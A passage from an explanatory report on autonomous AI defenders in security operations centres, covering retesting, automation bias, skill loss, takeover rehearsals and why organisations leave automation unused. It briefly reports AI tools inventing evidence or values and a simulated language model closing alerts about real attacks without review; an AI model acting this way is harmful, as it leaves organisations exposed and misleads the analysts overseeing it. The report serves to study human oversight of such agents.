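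The best retest runs both versions on the same cases, because totals can hide a serious loss. If the old version caught 190 of 200 planted attacks and the new one catches 192, the new version might have gained eight attacks and lost six that the old one caught. If all six involve stolen administrator accounts, the SOC may not want the update, despite the higher score. Until the SOC has checked which attacks the new version misses, it can go back to having the defender propose actions for approval.

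Some of the test cases should be new each time, because developers may have adjusted the software to pass the old ones and because attackers change their methods.

### Experiments with people and agents

These tests can show how reliable the software is, but people may still use reliable software badly. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, warn that language models can encourage over-reliance even when they improve accuracy. A SOC therefore also needs evidence of how well people and agents perform together.

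Random assignment is the best way to test whether an agent helps a team, though it requires many teams. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues describe a trial in Estonia in 2022. Six teams monitored a simulated power grid while trying to stop one another from completing their objectives. Three teams, chosen at random, had a prototype defensive agent. There are 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so even if the agent had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that the three teams that performed best were the ones that had it. Six teams can therefore provide only limited evidence, however well the exercise is run.

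Du, Prébot and colleagues (2025) studied teams of people and autonomous agents in *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams*. The publication list in *Year in Review 2024* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory (DDMLab), includes the paper. A cognitive agent is a program that makes choices according to a theory of how people decide. The lab's director, Cleotilde Gonzalez, developed a theory in which people recall how similar situations turned out and choose what worked.

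This kind of teammate might be easier to anticipate than one that learned by maximising a reward, but it might also miss the same attacks as its partner. A team's score can't separate these effects, because a good agent can make up for a person who has stopped paying attention. An experiment on trust calibration would also have to record what the person does when the agent is wrong.

### A game against an automated attacker

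Another experiment, *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), compared people and automated defenders doing the same job separately. The participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They said they worked in software and IT services, but they weren't necessarily security analysts. Of the 83 who started the game, 80 finished.

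Each player defended six connected points in a cloud system. The points held different amounts of data. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one point to protect while an automated attacker chose one to attack. The player lost the data at a point only if the attacker chose it and the player didn't. The score was the share of all the data that stayed safe.

Forty players saw a table of payoffs and, after each round, the attacker's choice and their own reward. The other 40 also saw forecasts on the map, calculated from a model of the attacker, but were not told which point to defend. Two reinforcement-learning programs also played the defender in simulations, one of which used the same model of the attacker. No player worked with an automated defender.

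Players with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data on average, compared with 85.3% for players without them. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 percentage points worse to 1.9 points better with forecasts, so the study didn't show that forecasts help. It had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large. Aref and colleagues estimate that a follow-up would need about 175 players in each group to detect a small effect.

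These scores are less impressive than they look, because the attacker can take at most one point per round and even a poor defender keeps most of the data. If both sides chose at random, they would choose the same point one time in six and the defender would keep 86.1% on average. This leaves little room for the score to distinguish good defenders from bad ones. The comparison doesn't mean that people played no better than chance, because the attacker became more selective as the game went on.

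The ranking also changed during the game. People did better than both programs in the first ten rounds, worse in the next ten, and better again in the last 20. In the final ten rounds, players with forecasts came first, then players without them, then the program with the attacker model, then the other program. The gaps were small, and the researchers treat the comparison between people and programs as descriptive.

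The programs had to learn during the same 40 rounds, and they chose at random about two thirds of the time in the first ten. An organisation would train such a program for much longer before using it, so the results don't show that people beat AI at cyber defence.

The clearest result was that people were more likely to repeat a choice after a success than after a failure. Players with forecasts defended the same point again 36% of the time after a successful defence and 13% of the time after a failure. For players without forecasts, the figures were 27% and 8%. Choosing at random would repeat the point about 17% of the time, and the programs showed no comparable pattern. Aref and colleagues suggest that losses weigh more heavily on people than equal gains, but concede that a simple habit of repeating what worked would produce the same pattern. If analysts judge an autonomous defender in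 this way, one recent mistake could affect their trust more than months of results, but the game didn't test this because its players had no such defender.

Players with forecasts also finished faster, in a median of 255 seconds compared with 342 for those without. They may have used the forecasts to think more efficiently or followed them without thinking. Aref and colleagues propose testing this by adding some wrong forecasts, because players who just follow them would then lose more data. The players had also chosen which version of the game to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

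### From games to a working SOC

Experiments of this kind are common in research on people and machines working together. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which were laboratory studies with limited applicability to real work.

One reason to be cautious about games with lay players is that the players lack security experience. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* reports that players with less expertise in the security competition were more likely to prompt the AI repeatedly in the hope of getting an answer. Some beginners used it to learn what they were missing and solved puzzles they could not have solved otherwise. Experienced analysts might rely on an AI system differently from either group.

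The structure of the game is probably a bigger problem than the choice of players. An attack came in every round, and the player saw the attacker's choice right afterwards. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts, one alert in a thousand is an attack, and nobody tells the analyst which attacks she missed. Professional analysts playing the same game would still get feedback that their work rarely provides. A more useful experiment would give analysts a long queue of mostly harmless alerts, include a few attacks that the defender clears, and reveal the misses only at the end.

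## What happens when analysts rely too much

When a defender wrongly clears an attack, its verdict can make the analyst reviewing the case less likely to catch the mistake. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer instead of searching for evidence. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), who reviewed research on automation in SOCs, describe over-reliant analysts who stop looking for information that would confirm or contradict the system. They link this bias to complacency, or watching a system less closely because it is usually right.

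### From a wrong verdict to a missed attack

Suppose an intruder's script runs on an accountant's laptop, and the defender reports that it is the finance department's monthly macro. The analyst reads this conclusion before she looks at any evidence, so she asks whether the script could be the macro, when she would otherwise have asked what it did. She opens the defender's search, sees that finance does run a macro on that day every month, and closes the case after two minutes. Everything she checked was true, but she never looked up the unfamiliar address the script contacted.

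The closed case can then mislead others. Its record shows that the defender and an analyst both judged the script harmless, although the analyst barely investigated. One security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggested that language models could triage alerts by comparing them with past ones and recommending the same response. If the intruder's script ran on another laptop a month later, such a system could match it to the closed case and repeat the mistake. In a Russian article on AI investigators, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) also warns against treating a closed alert as a finished investigation, because related events may still need checking.

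Over-reliance makes the autonomous defender look more accurate. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 "harmless" verdicts are wrong. If analysts catch 11 of them, the SOC's records show an error rate of 1.1%. If the analysts become less careful and catch only two, the recorded rate falls to 0.2%. A manager may then decide that the defender needs less checking.

### A trial with planted mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) measured how wrong verdicts affect professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent in the trial. The 167 participants each judged 25 emails from a set that Microsoft employees had reported, and earned more if they were fast and accurate.

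Bono randomly assigned analysts to three groups. The first group, of 52, worked without AI. The second, of 56, saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. These analysts were also told that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The third, of 59, saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue included one malicious email that the agent supposedly considered harmless, with a plausible explanation, and one harmless email that it supposedly considered malicious. The analysts made these errors:

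| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the verdict | Wrong answers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as those who worked without AI. This trial is probably the source of Antipov's claim that analysts missed three times as many attacks when a neural network had labelled them "safe". Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.4 and 5.

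The order of the emails may also explain some of the difference, because analysts with the agent always saw this email after the ones the agent called malicious. Results from the group that saw the same order without verdicts could have settled this, but Bono doesn't report how that group did on the planted errors.

The agent's correct verdicts led analysts to wrongly flag far fewer harmless emails. Bono also concludes that analysts didn't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, which may be right, but the evidence is weak. The six-point difference on planted false alarms could be due to chance, and the data are also compatible with an effect of about 25 points.

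Based on the rates in the table, showing analysts the agent's verdicts reduces missed attacks overall only if the agent misses less than about 17% of attacks. If the agent misses a fraction q, analysts miss 0.12(1 − q) + 0.46q with its verdicts and 0.18(1 − q) + 0.17q without them, and the two are equal when q is about 17%. However, the difference between 12% and 18% could be due to chance, in which case showing the verdicts may not prevent any misses.

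In the actual product, the agent closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono estimates that analysts then find 3 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of emails that are malicious. Bono sees little benefit in having analysts review the closed emails, because analysts tend to agree with the agent's classifications.

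This understates the value of review, since analysts caught 54% of the planted misses even when shown a wrong verdict. Bono also considered an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. If that agent closed emails without analysts seeing them, the agent and analysts together would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. Adjusted for experience, the estimated loss was four points, which could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss.

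*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation of 73 attack cases. When simulated people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could close alerts and isolate targets by itself, only 17 attacks were contained, though in a median of 8.9 minutes. Human reviews fell from 76 a day to six, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks.

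### Wrong advice on unfamiliar tasks

People have more trouble resisting wrong advice when they can't judge the evidence themselves. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who weren't professional analysts. In one task, 34 participants each judged six emails, three alone and three with the language model Llama 2. In the other, 24 people with computer science backgrounds each judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and then two with GPT-4.

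With help, people caught 94% of phishing emails, up from 91%, and 75% of intrusions, up from 59%. Everyone did the intrusion task alone first, so some of the improvement on that task may have come from practice.

The model's advice led participants to correct a wrong answer 14 times on the phishing task and 14 times on the intrusion task. It also led them to abandon a correct answer three times on phishing and five times on intrusion. They ignored correct advice eight times on phishing and six times on intrusion, so under-reliance was at least as common as over-reliance.

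The five intrusion cases are more worrying given how few wrong answers GPT-4 gave on that task. Judging by the published percentages, it gave only about six clearly wrong answers, while Llama 2 gave about 12 on phishing. If the researchers counted answers and cases in the same way, nearly every wrong answer about an intrusion misled someone who had been right, compared with about a quarter of those about phishing. Participants in the phishing task were also more likely to follow advice that sounded certain.

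The focus groups by Pekaric and colleagues showed a similar contrast between easy and hard tasks. Eleven master's students worked unaided, and ten used any language model they liked. For one legitimate email, 88% of the aided group answered correctly, compared with 18% of the unaided group. But on a hard question about defence, several aided students chose the wrong strategy. They also tended to recommend redundancy (spare systems) against attacks where it offers little protection. Their answers don't show whether the models suggested these mistakes or the students misunderstood correct advice.

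Pekaric and colleagues also conclude that psychologically resilient people use language models better. They base this on ten aided students whose resilience scores were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. That is far too little evidence for choosing which analysts should work with an agent.

Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reports that analysts who used a tool from the vendor Dropzone AI in simulated investigations were 22–29% more accurate and 45–61% faster, but these averages don't measure how often the analysts caught the tool's mistakes.

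### What analysts say and what they do

Jonas Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Almost all 25 gave over-reliance their highest risk rating.

Earlier research often found that false positives troubled SOC staff most. These practitioners worried more about false negatives, where a language model dismisses a real attack and an analyst accepts its answer. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

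They blamed overreliance on inexperience, habit, time pressure and exhaustion. They also said that a wrong explanation can be coherent, and that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with software. One manager predicted that analysts would skip a review because the tool had worked before, and keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. The true number is probably higher, since interviewees may not want to look careless. But the interviewers asked participants to rate over-reliance as one of five named risks, which may have made it seem more important. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners fear, but they can't show how often analysts accept wrong verdicts.

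People may also fail to check AI judgements other than the ones they say they distrust. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that the training organisation SANS surveyed 536 security and IT professionals. They were fairly comfortable with AI classifying threats but much less comfortable with it confirming that an attack was real. In Bono's trial, though, the clearest harm came from verdicts that an attack was harmless.

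*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, based on fieldwork at the university SOC, provides some evidence of how analysts behaved. It reports seven tickets on which the Companion and the analyst completely disagreed. In all seven, the Companion called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless, although only one disagreement was clearly the Companion's mistake. The paper also cites the fabricated domain that an analyst caught as evidence that people stayed vigilant.

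These cases show that analysts were willing to overrule the Companion, but no analyst changed a "harmless" verdict to "malicious". Either the Companion never labeled an attack "harmless" on those tickets, or nobody noticed when it did. Planted errors would have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

### Losing the skill to take over

Over-reliance can also leave analysts unable to do the work when the software fails. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers leave people the tasks they can't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators who rarely control the plant by hand lose the skill they would need. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

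Tier 1 analysts learn what is normal in an organisation by investigating hundreds of dull alerts. If an agent handles those alerts, new analysts may have to supervise work they have never done. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a SOC could raise a generation of analysts who couldn't function without language models. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although others thought it helped junior staff most.

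Using a model doesn't have to reduce learning. A security chief in the same study had introduced one to write training material and tests for new employees, and said they now learned the job much faster. An engineer was pleased that junior analysts could ask a model their questions, which gave senior colleagues more time for other work. But those colleagues may have fewer chances to notice what the juniors don't understand.

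There is very little direct evidence that SOC analysts are losing skills. Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, lists eroding skills among the main risks of AI in SOCs, but this is a warning rather than a measured decline. In Strike48's survey, 42% of respondents reported retraining junior analysts to supervise agents, but that doesn't show that the analysts' investigation skills have declined or that junior posts have disappeared.

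In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8–9 percentage points more malicious emails than the others. Bono suggests that the newer analysts spend more of their working day on reported emails. If so, analysts may lose some skill at a task when they stop doing it, even as they gain experience elsewhere. But Bono compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they changed jobs.

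Tariq and colleagues found that participants who began with Llama 2 did better when they later worked alone, and suggested that the model can teach people. However, performance rose through the session in both orders, so practice could also explain the improvement. A 30-minute session also can't show how years of working with an agent affect an analyst's skill. A more informative study would test analysts without the agent before it is introduced and every six months afterwards, and compare them with a similar team that doesn't use one.

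### Judging the case first

There is even less evidence for remedies. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how trust signals, such as confidence scores, affect analysts' decisions. The remedies discussed here are plausible, but the trials above didn't test whether they reduce over-reliance in a working SOC.

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to have the analyst judge a case before she sees the verdict. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious. An agent that catches 80% of those and is right in 80% of its alarms would clear 880 emails, including 24 attacks. With the error rates and average times from Bono's trial, reviewing the cleared emails would give these results:

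| Review of the 880 cleared emails | Attacks found | Harmless emails wrongly flagged | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the verdict visible | 13 | 120 | 12.3 hours |
| With the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 13.9 hours |

When analysts can't see the verdict, they take 1.6 hours longer and find seven more attacks, but they also raise 180 more false alarms. If they then saw the verdicts and spent another minute on each of the 320 disagreements, the total time would rise to about 19 hours. These times are rough because the average times in Bono's paper are inconsistent with its separate figures for malicious and harmless emails.

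Analysts who make their own judgement first can still be swayed by wrong advice. The eight people in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* who followed wrong advice had all begun with the right answer. The SOC could ask an analyst who changes her mind to record the new evidence that persuaded her. If her only new evidence is the system's verdict, she should keep the case open.

No SOC could do this for every alert in the earlier example. The defender clears 9,891 alerts a day, which would take analysts about 1,650 hours at ten minutes each. The SOC could instead choose 20 cases a day that analysts already review and that involve servers or administrator accounts. If writing down an initial judgement takes two minutes, the 20 cases would add 40 minutes of work a day.

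Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review recommends more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, with analysts overseeing the ambiguous ones. This may also suit analysts, since a survey of 720 of them found that they preferred either people or automation to handle a task completely, with little desire for anything in between (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025, *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*). However, their preference doesn't show which arrangement catches more attacks.

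More human review can lower detection if analysts can only cancel alarms. In a simulation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), increasing review from 12% of alerts to all of them cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%. It also lowered detection from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the simulated analysts dismissed a tenth of the real attacks they saw. Reviewing cases that the defender has cleared can raise detection but not lower it, though it also adds false alarms.

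One suggestion from the interviews is to have a second model check the first, but both models can miss the same attacks. All five kinds of agent that Tsegai and colleagues studied missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts, so even when all five agreed that an alert was harmless, it could still be an attack.

### Planted errors and manual practice

Besides planting attacks to test the defender, a SOC can plant wrong verdicts to test the analysts who review its work. It can stage a safe imitation of an attack and attach a plausible but false "harmless" verdict, much as Bono did with the emails. A debriefing should then show analysts which search would have revealed the mistake.

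If each analyst on a team of 12 reviewed three such cases a month, the team would do 36 reviews. They would miss about six if they were as careful as Bono's unaided group, and about 17 if they were as easily misled as the group with the agent. This would take about 12 hours a month, allowing ten minutes for each review, an hour to prepare each case and 15 minutes to debrief each analyst.

Analysts may warn each other about a planted case, so the reviews should happen close together or use slightly different versions of it. Managers also shouldn't punish people for failing. Otherwise analysts may protect themselves by escalating everything, which would improve their test scores but fill the queue with false alarms. Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted language models to lean towards false positives, which would also add false alarms to the queue.

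Manual practice helps people keep the skills that supervision doesn't use. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators could take manual control for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. An analyst could spend two hours a week investigating real tickets with the defender's output hidden.

She still closes tickets during the practice, so the time isn't all lost. At ten minutes per ticket by hand, she finishes 12 in two hours. If the defender would have saved her 40% of that time, which is within the range estimated for the Companion, the same tickets would have taken 72 minutes. The practice therefore adds 48 minutes of work per analyst each week, or 9.6 hours for the team of 12. The defender should keep running in the background while someone else watches for urgent attacks.

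Both exercises should include ordinary cases as well as dramatic ones. An analyst who practises only on ransomware may become very good at recognising it and still accept the wrong explanation for a finance macro.

### Rehearsing a takeover

A skilled analyst can still struggle to take over if she doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An analyst who needs that long to understand an attack may be too late, because intruders take an average of 29 minutes to get further into a network.

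Suppose the defender's provider has an outage during an attack. The analyst on duty has to piece together what the defender would normally tell her in a handover report. Her investigation also builds on the defender's assumptions. If it wrongly cleared the first infected laptop, she may start with the second and miss where the intruder got in. She should therefore recheck anything the defender cleared in connection with the attack before relying on its timeline.

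When the autonomous defender is down, analysts can't do all its work by hand. In a SOC that gets 10,000 alerts a day, about 1,667 arrive during a four-hour outage. Six analysts who spend ten minutes on each alert can investigate 144 of them, or roughly 9%. The SOC has to decide beforehand which alerts to investigate first, such as those about stolen passwords and the payment server, and which automatic blocks can work without the defender.

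A rehearsal can test all of this with a staged attack. Halfway through, the organiser hides the autonomous defender's screen without warning and gives the analysts only the external record of its actions. The analysts have to reconstruct what happened, contain the staged attack and hand control back without reversing each other's work. Throughout the exercise, the defender continues to protect real systems while someone outside the exercise watches it.

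If six analysts each spend two hours on the rehearsal and the organisers need eight hours to prepare and review it, each session takes 20 hours of staff time, or 80 hours a year if the SOC holds one every quarter. The most useful measure is the time until the team takes its first correct containment action. If that is 45 minutes, the SOC needs a faster handover, more people on call or simple automatic blocks that work without the defender.

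## Why organisations leave defensive automation unused

A SOC that worries about missed attacks may leave its autonomous defender switched off, and sometimes that is the right decision. Leaving it off counts as disuse only if the automation would have helped, after allowing for its mistakes and the time people spend checking it.

In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, about 80% of the alarms about password-stealing programs were real, compared with 1.5% of those about unusual scripts. Isolating a laptop without approval was worthwhile when more than 3.8% of alarms were real. Leaving automatic isolation off is therefore a justified refusal for scripts but disuse for password stealers. If the product has only one switch for both, the team may well turn off all automatic isolation, including for password stealers, after a week of complaints from people whose laptops were isolated because of script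 alarms.

A justified refusal can also go out of date. Suppose a SOC tried an assistant in 2024 and dropped it because it invented evidence. The decision was sound for that version. If later versions are much better and nobody repeats the test, the refusal turns into disuse without anyone making a new decision.

### False alarms and the Target breach

The best-known case of unused defensive automation is probably the theft of about 40 million payment-card numbers from the US retailer Target in late 2013. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses because Target had not finished its own investigation.

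Thieves reportedly got into Target's network on 12 November with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had infected most of the tills with a program that copied card data from memory. That day they also installed a second program on a Target server to send the data out. Target's FireEye malware detection software raised an urgent alert, and did so again when the thieves installed new versions on 2 and 3 December. The security team didn't respond. It had also switched off FireEye's automatic malware deletion. Data began leaving the network on 2 December, and Target learned of the breach only when the Justice Department contacted it ten days later.

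Automatic deletion would probably have delayed the thieves and might have stopped them. The committee's staff wrote only that it "could have potentially blocked" the second program, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that. Deleting the program on 30 November, two days before the thieves used it, would have removed their way of getting the data out. But they had been inside the network for 18 days and could have tried again with a version that FireEye didn't recognise.

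The staff also pointed out that Target could have followed up the alerts, which would have been about as likely to succeed. An analyst who read the first alert the next morning would still have been a day ahead of the thieves. The case is therefore better evidence that organisations should follow up alerts than that they should leave automatic deletion on.

Many of FireEye's other customers apparently made the same choice. *Target ignored its own warning system* (DataBreaches.net, 2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two experts gave their impression that the vast majority turned automatic deletion off, because it wrongly flagged harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. False alarms may also explain why nobody acted on the alerts. FireEye gave them the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee's staff thought the team could have taken such an alert for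 a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The article adds that staff at Neiman Marcus, another retailer, ignored almost 60,000 alarms for that reason during a breach.

Switching off automatic malware deletion is defensible if someone reviews every alert promptly, but Target had neither automatic deletion nor prompt review. A SOC that turns off an automatic response should decide who will do the work instead and how soon after an alert.

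### The CrowdStrike outage

Organisations also have reason to fear that security software will disrupt their business. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed Windows computers around the world, about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

The outage is a good reason to be careful with software that has deep access to every computer, but it is weak evidence about whether a defender should isolate laptops. The crash came from a faulty update to Falcon, not from a misjudged alert or a bad choice of response, so a customer who had switched off every automatic response would still have crashed.

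The scale of the CrowdStrike failure and the slow recovery matter for containment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update the same morning, but many computers couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. A defender that wrongly isolated a thousand laptops would cause similar trouble if they could only be released through the defender. A SOC can reduce this risk while keeping the automation on by trying updates on a few computers first, limiting the number of isolations per hour and keeping a separate way to reverse them.

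### When checking takes too long

Some teams ignore a tool because it makes them slower. Let m be the minutes an alert takes by hand, r the minutes an analyst spends reading the assistant's report, v the minutes she spends checking it, and q the share of alerts she then has to redo by hand. The assistant saves time only if:

r + v + qm < m

Suppose an alert takes 20 minutes by hand, the report takes two minutes to read and eight to check, and the analyst redoes one alert in ten. Each alert then takes 2 + 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 minutes on average. The table compares this with three other cases:

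| Case | Reading | Checking | Redone by hand | Minutes per alert | Alerts in 40 analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | – | 20 | 120 |
| Quick to check | 2 min | 8 min | 10% | 12 | 200 |
| Slow to check | 2 min | 17 min | 10% | 21 | 114 |
| Often wrong | 2 min | 8 min | 60% | 22 | 109 |

With these numbers, the assistant stops saving time once checking takes more than 16 minutes. Beyond that, ignoring it is sensible unless it also finds attacks that the analyst would miss. The formula measures only time, so if an analyst makes v small by not checking, the assistant will appear to save a lot of time even though she is accepting its mistakes.

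The assistant also needs maintenance. If it saves eight minutes per alert but an engineer spends ten hours a week correcting its instructions and repairing its connections, it must handle more than 75 alerts a week to save any time overall. A small SOC may have good reason to do without it.

Whether an assistant saves time can differ between types of alert within the same SOC. Suppose a reported email takes ten minutes to handle by hand, while the assistant's report takes one minute to read and three to check. If one email in 20 must then be redone by hand, the average falls to 4.5 minutes. An analyst might sensibly use the assistant on every email and never on a script that takes 17 minutes to check. A manager who saw only that she used it on 40% of alerts could easily mistake this for disuse.

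### What practitioners report

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, looked at why practitioners do and don't use language models in SOCs. They collected posts from security forums on the website Reddit and analysed the 892 relevant ones, written between December 2022 and September 2025. They sorted the opinions by subject:

| Subject | Positive posts | Negative posts |
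|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Privacy and security | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

The very poor reliability figures are not an error rate, because people rarely post about a tool giving the right answer again. It is more informative that many practitioners found the tools fast and useful while so few praised their reliability, as one would expect if the tools were helpful but needed checking.

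Ten posts were complaints about the checking itself. One practitioner, whose employer had replaced its playbook software with a language-model workflow, reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. A senior analyst elsewhere reported that average triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two. Both reports could be right, because checking times and error rates may have been very different in the two workplaces. The senior analyst's team also didn't let the model take any actions.

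Of the 373 posts that mentioned adoption, 200 described active use, 123 described evaluating a tool and 50 described neither. Most of the use was modest. Of the posts describing active use, 28% mentioned writing scripts and searches and 26% mentioned reports, but only 18% mentioned triage or incident response. An analyst can test a script or reread a report on the spot, so checking that work usually takes little effort.

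Some of the refusals in the posts look well founded. In 20 posts, people said they had tried a tool but not adopted it, mainly because it performed poorly or cost too much. In 11 posts, people preferred ordinary automation, which is a good choice if a script does the same job predictably for less money. In 10, people described employers' restrictions on public models, mostly to protect confidential data. In only 9 did people express a general dislike of the technology, usually without much explanation.

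The study provides a useful list of reasons but doesn't show how common each one is, because Nath and colleagues counted posts rather than organisations, and almost all the posts came from one forum. They couldn't confirm anyone's job, and they note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than other practitioners. The posts end in September 2025, so complaints about reliability may not apply to current models.

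### Tools that don't fit the work

Even an accurate tool can get in the way of a security team's work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, published in April 2026, describes an example. Two doctoral students worked remotely in a multinational company's security team between July and November 2025. The study's 18 participants included analysts and their managers. The students built three tools with the team, and the first versions disrupted its work.

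One tool wrote log searches from a collection of examples, most of which came from the security vendor's website, and it wrote poor ones for anything those examples didn't cover. It also had no separate place for the details of an alert, so it filled in generic or invented values, and an analyst who has to replace half the values in a search may as well write it herself.

The researchers added a box for log data to the tool and asked the analysts for examples from their own investigations. The analysts were too busy to provide many until the SOC's director told them to. After these changes, the analysts used the tool more often and found it much less disruptive. One thought it seemed better than the vendor's search assistant, which didn't have access to some of the company's important logs.

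The second tool was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security platform. To be useful, it had to query internal systems by itself, but the company's AI governance team had approved access only to data on the server that ran the model. Development paused while the researchers wrote a new proposal, but the talks didn't lead to approval. Analysts had to feed the tool data by hand, and it ran slowly on a share of one graphics processor. The governance team had reason to be careful about giving a model access to internal systems. Still, a tool for repetitive data gathering loses most of its value if people have to gather the data for it. The company might have done better to approve a narrow, read-only connection or stop the project.

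The third tool drafted accounts of what had caused an incident. Analysts reported that it saved time and that its suggestions became more relevant with each version. One recent recruit regularly started investigations by using it. This is good for adoption, but the recruit then sees the model's explanation before the evidence. In the Microsoft phishing trial, a wrong verdict shown in that order misled analysts. Another analyst used the tools only for things they didn't know, which seems sensible.

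*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues about the same fieldwork, describes how the project began. The researchers showed the team a demonstration tool, then talked to the head of security, the SOC's director, the legal team and the analysts before deciding what to build. The idea for the third tool came partly from the lawyers, who found the meetings after serious incidents exhausting. Someone at the company introduced the researchers to colleagues, and in the early months mentioning this person's name was enough to get some requests approved.

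The researchers conclude that building the tools with analysts led to their adoption. This is plausible, but they had no comparison team that received the same tools without helping to build them. Better examples and an instruction from the director might have been enough. The researchers also evaluated their own tools in a single SOC and didn't measure the time saved under controlled conditions.

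Poor fit may be widespread. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a vendor's page about a survey by the training organisation SANS, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Elastic sees a risk of over-reliance, since nobody has decided who checks the output. The missing workflow can also lead to disuse, because an analyst under pressure can easily skip a tool that isn't part of the procedure. The SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026) adds that AI is reaching SOCs faster and with less preparation than earlier technologies did.

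### Blame

The engineer who controls automatic isolation can have a good personal reason to leave it off even when the company would gain from it. If an autonomous defender wrongly isolates an accountant's laptop, the accountant calls the help desk and someone asks who switched the feature on. But people blame the intruder for any damage an infected laptop causes while the defender waits for approval to isolate it.

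The earlier cost rule weighs a wrongful isolation against a delay. With the company's costs, isolating a laptop is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 3.8% chance of being real. If a wrongful isolation causes the engineer ten times as much trouble as a delay, her own threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Alarms about password stealers are real 80% of the time, so isolating the laptop is worthwhile for the company but not for her.

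If a manager has approved the setting in writing and handles the complaints, a wrongful isolation might cause the engineer no more trouble than a delay would. Her threshold would then fall to 50%, and she would switch the feature on for password stealers.

The evidence that fear of blame leads organisations to leave defensive automation unused is mostly anecdotal. A startup founder told CRN that people worry about being fired for taking down the chief executive's email. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* notes that an analyst who closes a ticket is responsible for the decision even if the AI gave her wrong information. Both sources describe a reason to avoid automation, but neither shows how often people switch it off for that reason.

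### Automation that stays in advisory mode

A SOC that follows the testing steps described earlier will start the defender in advisory mode, where it only recommends actions. Leaving it in that mode becomes disuse if the evidence is good enough to let it act.

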